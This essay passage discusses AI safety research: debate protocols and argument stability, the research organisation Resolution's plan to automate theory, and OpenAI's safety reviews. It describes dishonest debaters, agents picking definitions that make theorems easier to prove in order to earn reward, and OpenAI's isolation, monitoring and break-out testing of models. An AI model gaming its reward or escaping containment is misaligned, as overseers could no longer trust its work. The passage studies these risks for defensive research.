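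Dividing the work also risks producing solutions that don't fit together. Suppose one group proves that training reaches an equilibrium, and another proves that debaters are honest at equilibrium. Together, the theorems show that training produces honest debaters only if both apply to neural networks. The first may apply only to convex problems, where every downhill path leads to the lowest point, and training a neural network isn't a convex problem. UK AISI says that learning theory currently has this limitation. Someone therefore has to keep track of the assumptions, and a safety case is useful for this even if nobody completes it.

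A commenter on the institute's agenda doubted that debate would work but thought many of the agenda's research problems were useful anyway. The commenter also warned that some concepts may be too broad to define before applying them. For example, if a model of people is detailed enough, nearly all their errors look systematic. Irving answered with the approach he later set out in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, which assumes a limit on how often people are wrong without describing their errors.

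### Resolution

Irving's co-founders at Resolution came from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a startup that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that the organisation launched in June 2026 as Sequent. Irving wrote that the founders renamed it two weeks later because a new formal verification company was already called Sequent.

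The founders want 40 to 80 staff within two years. They don't think any single line of research is very likely to succeed. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the first research areas would be learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas (the characters a model can take on), agent foundations (the theory of what goals and rational choice are) and philosophy.

The founders put these areas in one organisation because a partial success in one could fill a gap in another. Complexity theorists might prove that a debate has a safe equilibrium, and learning theorists could then study whether practical training would reach it. Researchers studying personas might find out when during training a model's character is easiest to change, and a scalable oversight method could help decide what to change it to. The founders argue that separate organisations comparing notes every six months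 would have few chances to combine their work in this way before superintelligence arrives.

Resolution also plans scaled-down experiments on obstacles it expects from superhuman systems, but no large training runs. To study obfuscated arguments, for example, researchers could multiply two primes and build a false argument whose only flaw depends on the factors. If the primes are large enough, neither debater can find the flaw, but the researchers know where it is. They could then train small models under two protocols and see which protocol stops rewarding the dishonest debater. A factoring problem might be a poor stand-in for whatever a superhuman model finds hard to explain, so success would be weaker evidence than failure.

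Not everyone at Resolution expects to finish in time. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* describes plans to study concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. Its author thinks this work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and considers it more important to delay or stop the race to build it. The author is also unsure how much AI will speed up the team's research, which matters because Resolution's timetable depends on automation.

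### How far theory can be automated

Resolution is betting that theory is easier to automate than experimental research, because a program can check formal proofs. As a sign that models are ready, its founders point to recent mathematics, especially the disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. They expect their own work to look more like ordinary programming with AI agents, where people and models gradually build something large together.

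Proponents also want to use theory to discard bad ideas. Suppose agents produce 1,000 ideas, of which ten are good. An experiment passes all the good ideas and 5% of the others, leaving ten good ideas among about 60. If an attempted proof then rules out 90% of the remaining bad ideas, ten of the about 15 left are good. This requires the experiment and the proof to fail for different reasons. If both rely on the same mistaken definition of honesty, a bad idea that satisfies that definition will pass both.

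Irving also co-wrote, with Bowkis and colleagues, the strongest argument against relying on proofs, which is that experts can agree that a proof is correct and still disagree about what it implies. A machine can check that a conclusion follows from definitions, but not that the definitions describe the people and models a developer cares about.

Suppose an agent has to prove that a debate protocol works for stable arguments, and it defines an argument from 99 papers as stable if the conclusion survives errors about any 49 of them. An argument meets this definition only if all 99 papers agree. The theorem might be correct, and a proof checker would accept it, but it wouldn't cover a case where 66 papers support the conclusion and 33 don't. A person who knew the subject would probably notice this problem, but it would be much harder to notice in a definition that depends on 30 others, all written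 by agents.

An agent could also choose a bad definition without trying to deceive anyone. If its developers reward it for valid proofs, it will tend to choose definitions that make theorems easier to prove. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar danger when agents invent the measures they are later scored on, because a flaw in a measure affects all the research that uses it. Fifty theorems based on one bad definition of honesty would look like a large body of evidence, even though they would all share its flaw.

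Resolution's founders acknowledge that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, that current models lack the judgement of the best researchers, and that even a formal proof about a simple model leaves room for more testing. They plan to rely on human experts for that judgement and to collect data from them so that models can learn it. This could help, but Bowkis and colleagues think human feedback is unreliable for the task the models would be learning.

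Automation still has an advantage in theoretical work. A reviewer who trusts the proof checker can skip a hundred pages of proof and concentrate on the definitions and theorem statement, which may take up two pages. To review an automated experiment, they must examine the code, the data and the choice of test as well as the conclusion. Resolution's bet seems reasonable if people use the time they save to study those two pages, but it looks much worse if they use it to produce more theorems than anyone can interpret.

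### Safety cases at OpenAI

AI companies have begun to use safety cases too, but they rely on different evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use and again before public release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies most on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. As a model gains access, OpenAI relies more on evidence that the model is aligned.

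None of these protections depends on a theorem. Isolation and monitoring support Buhl and colleagues' fourth claim by limiting what a dishonest model could achieve. A debate theorem would have to support the evidence of alignment instead. To use one that way, OpenAI would need to train with a suitable protocol and measure whether the theorem's conditions hold. OpenAI can test its current barriers by attacking them, which is an advantage, but a developer can't use a barrier to decide whether to believe the research paper that comes out of the datacentre.

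OpenAI has also delayed training to gather evidence of this kind. In August 2026 it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It paused frontier training again after a model gained limited internet access in September. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The restart followed security work, but a developer could also make a large run wait for evidence about oversight.

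### Stability, from theorem to training decision

Suppose a developer wants to use Li and colleagues' debate protocol to train its next model on questions from AI research. The number of runs it needs depends heavily on ρ, the sensitivity of each split. With three rounds, catching a false answer 99% of the time takes about 290 runs if ρ is 4 and about 4,600 if ρ is 10. The developer therefore needs to know ρ for its own questions, and theorists cannot supply that value.

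Researchers could begin with finished projects whose conclusions people now trust. Experts would write out the best argument for each conclusion, divide it into sub-claims and state the rule that combines them. If the rule is explicit, such as following the majority of papers, a computer can calculate ρ, at least when the argument is small or has a simple structure. If the experts weigh the evidence by judgement, researchers would have to estimate ρ by changing some sub-claims and asking whether the conclusion still holds. UK AISI proposes tests of this kind with people and models.

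Testing only random changes would give a falsely reassuring result. When 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, a liar needs to misreport only 17 of the 66, but an experimenter who reverses the verdict on 17 of the 99 at random will overturn the conclusion only about once in 2,200 attempts. The experimenter therefore has to search for the most damaging changes. If the search finds three sets of changes that each overturn the conclusion, and no paper appears in more than one set, ρ must be at least 3. In this example, ρ is about 3.9. Failing to find more sets doesn't prove that ρ is small, so the developer should prefer arguments with explicit rules.

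The developer should also decide what it can afford before seeing the results. Suppose it sets a limit of 1,000 runs per answer, always uses three rounds, and gets these invented results:

| Human time the task takes | Typical ρ | Runs needed to catch a false answer 99% of the time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 | about 120 | Train with debate |
| 5 days | 5 | about 570 | Train with debate |
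| 15 days | 8 | about 2,400 | Leave out of training for now |

The trend in ρ matters as much as the individual rows. If ρ rises with the length of the task, as it does here, the developer has no reason to think the protocol will be practical for tasks that take months. A ρ near 3 at all three lengths would be some evidence that the protocol would remain practical with a more capable model. Researchers would learn something about a later system from either result without having to build it.

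Some arguments may be more sensitive than the typical values suggest, so the developer would still have to reject individual questions whose arguments are too sensitive. It shouldn't just reward the model for persuasive answers to those questions, because that would bring back the problem debate was meant to solve. Experts could look for independent evidence that makes the arguments more stable.

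The institute also wants theorists to prove a theorem that shows how to turn an unstable argument in ordinary language into a stable one, as they can already do in some other settings. It asks whether a protocol could require less stability if it only had to prevent deliberate mistakes, which are probably more harmful than accidental ones.

Finally, trained debaters may use different arguments from the ones experts write. The developer could check this in a small training run by measuring ρ again on a sample of the debaters' own arguments. If ρ stays within the limit, the developer has a reason to try a larger run, but should delay that run if ρ rises as the debaters improve.
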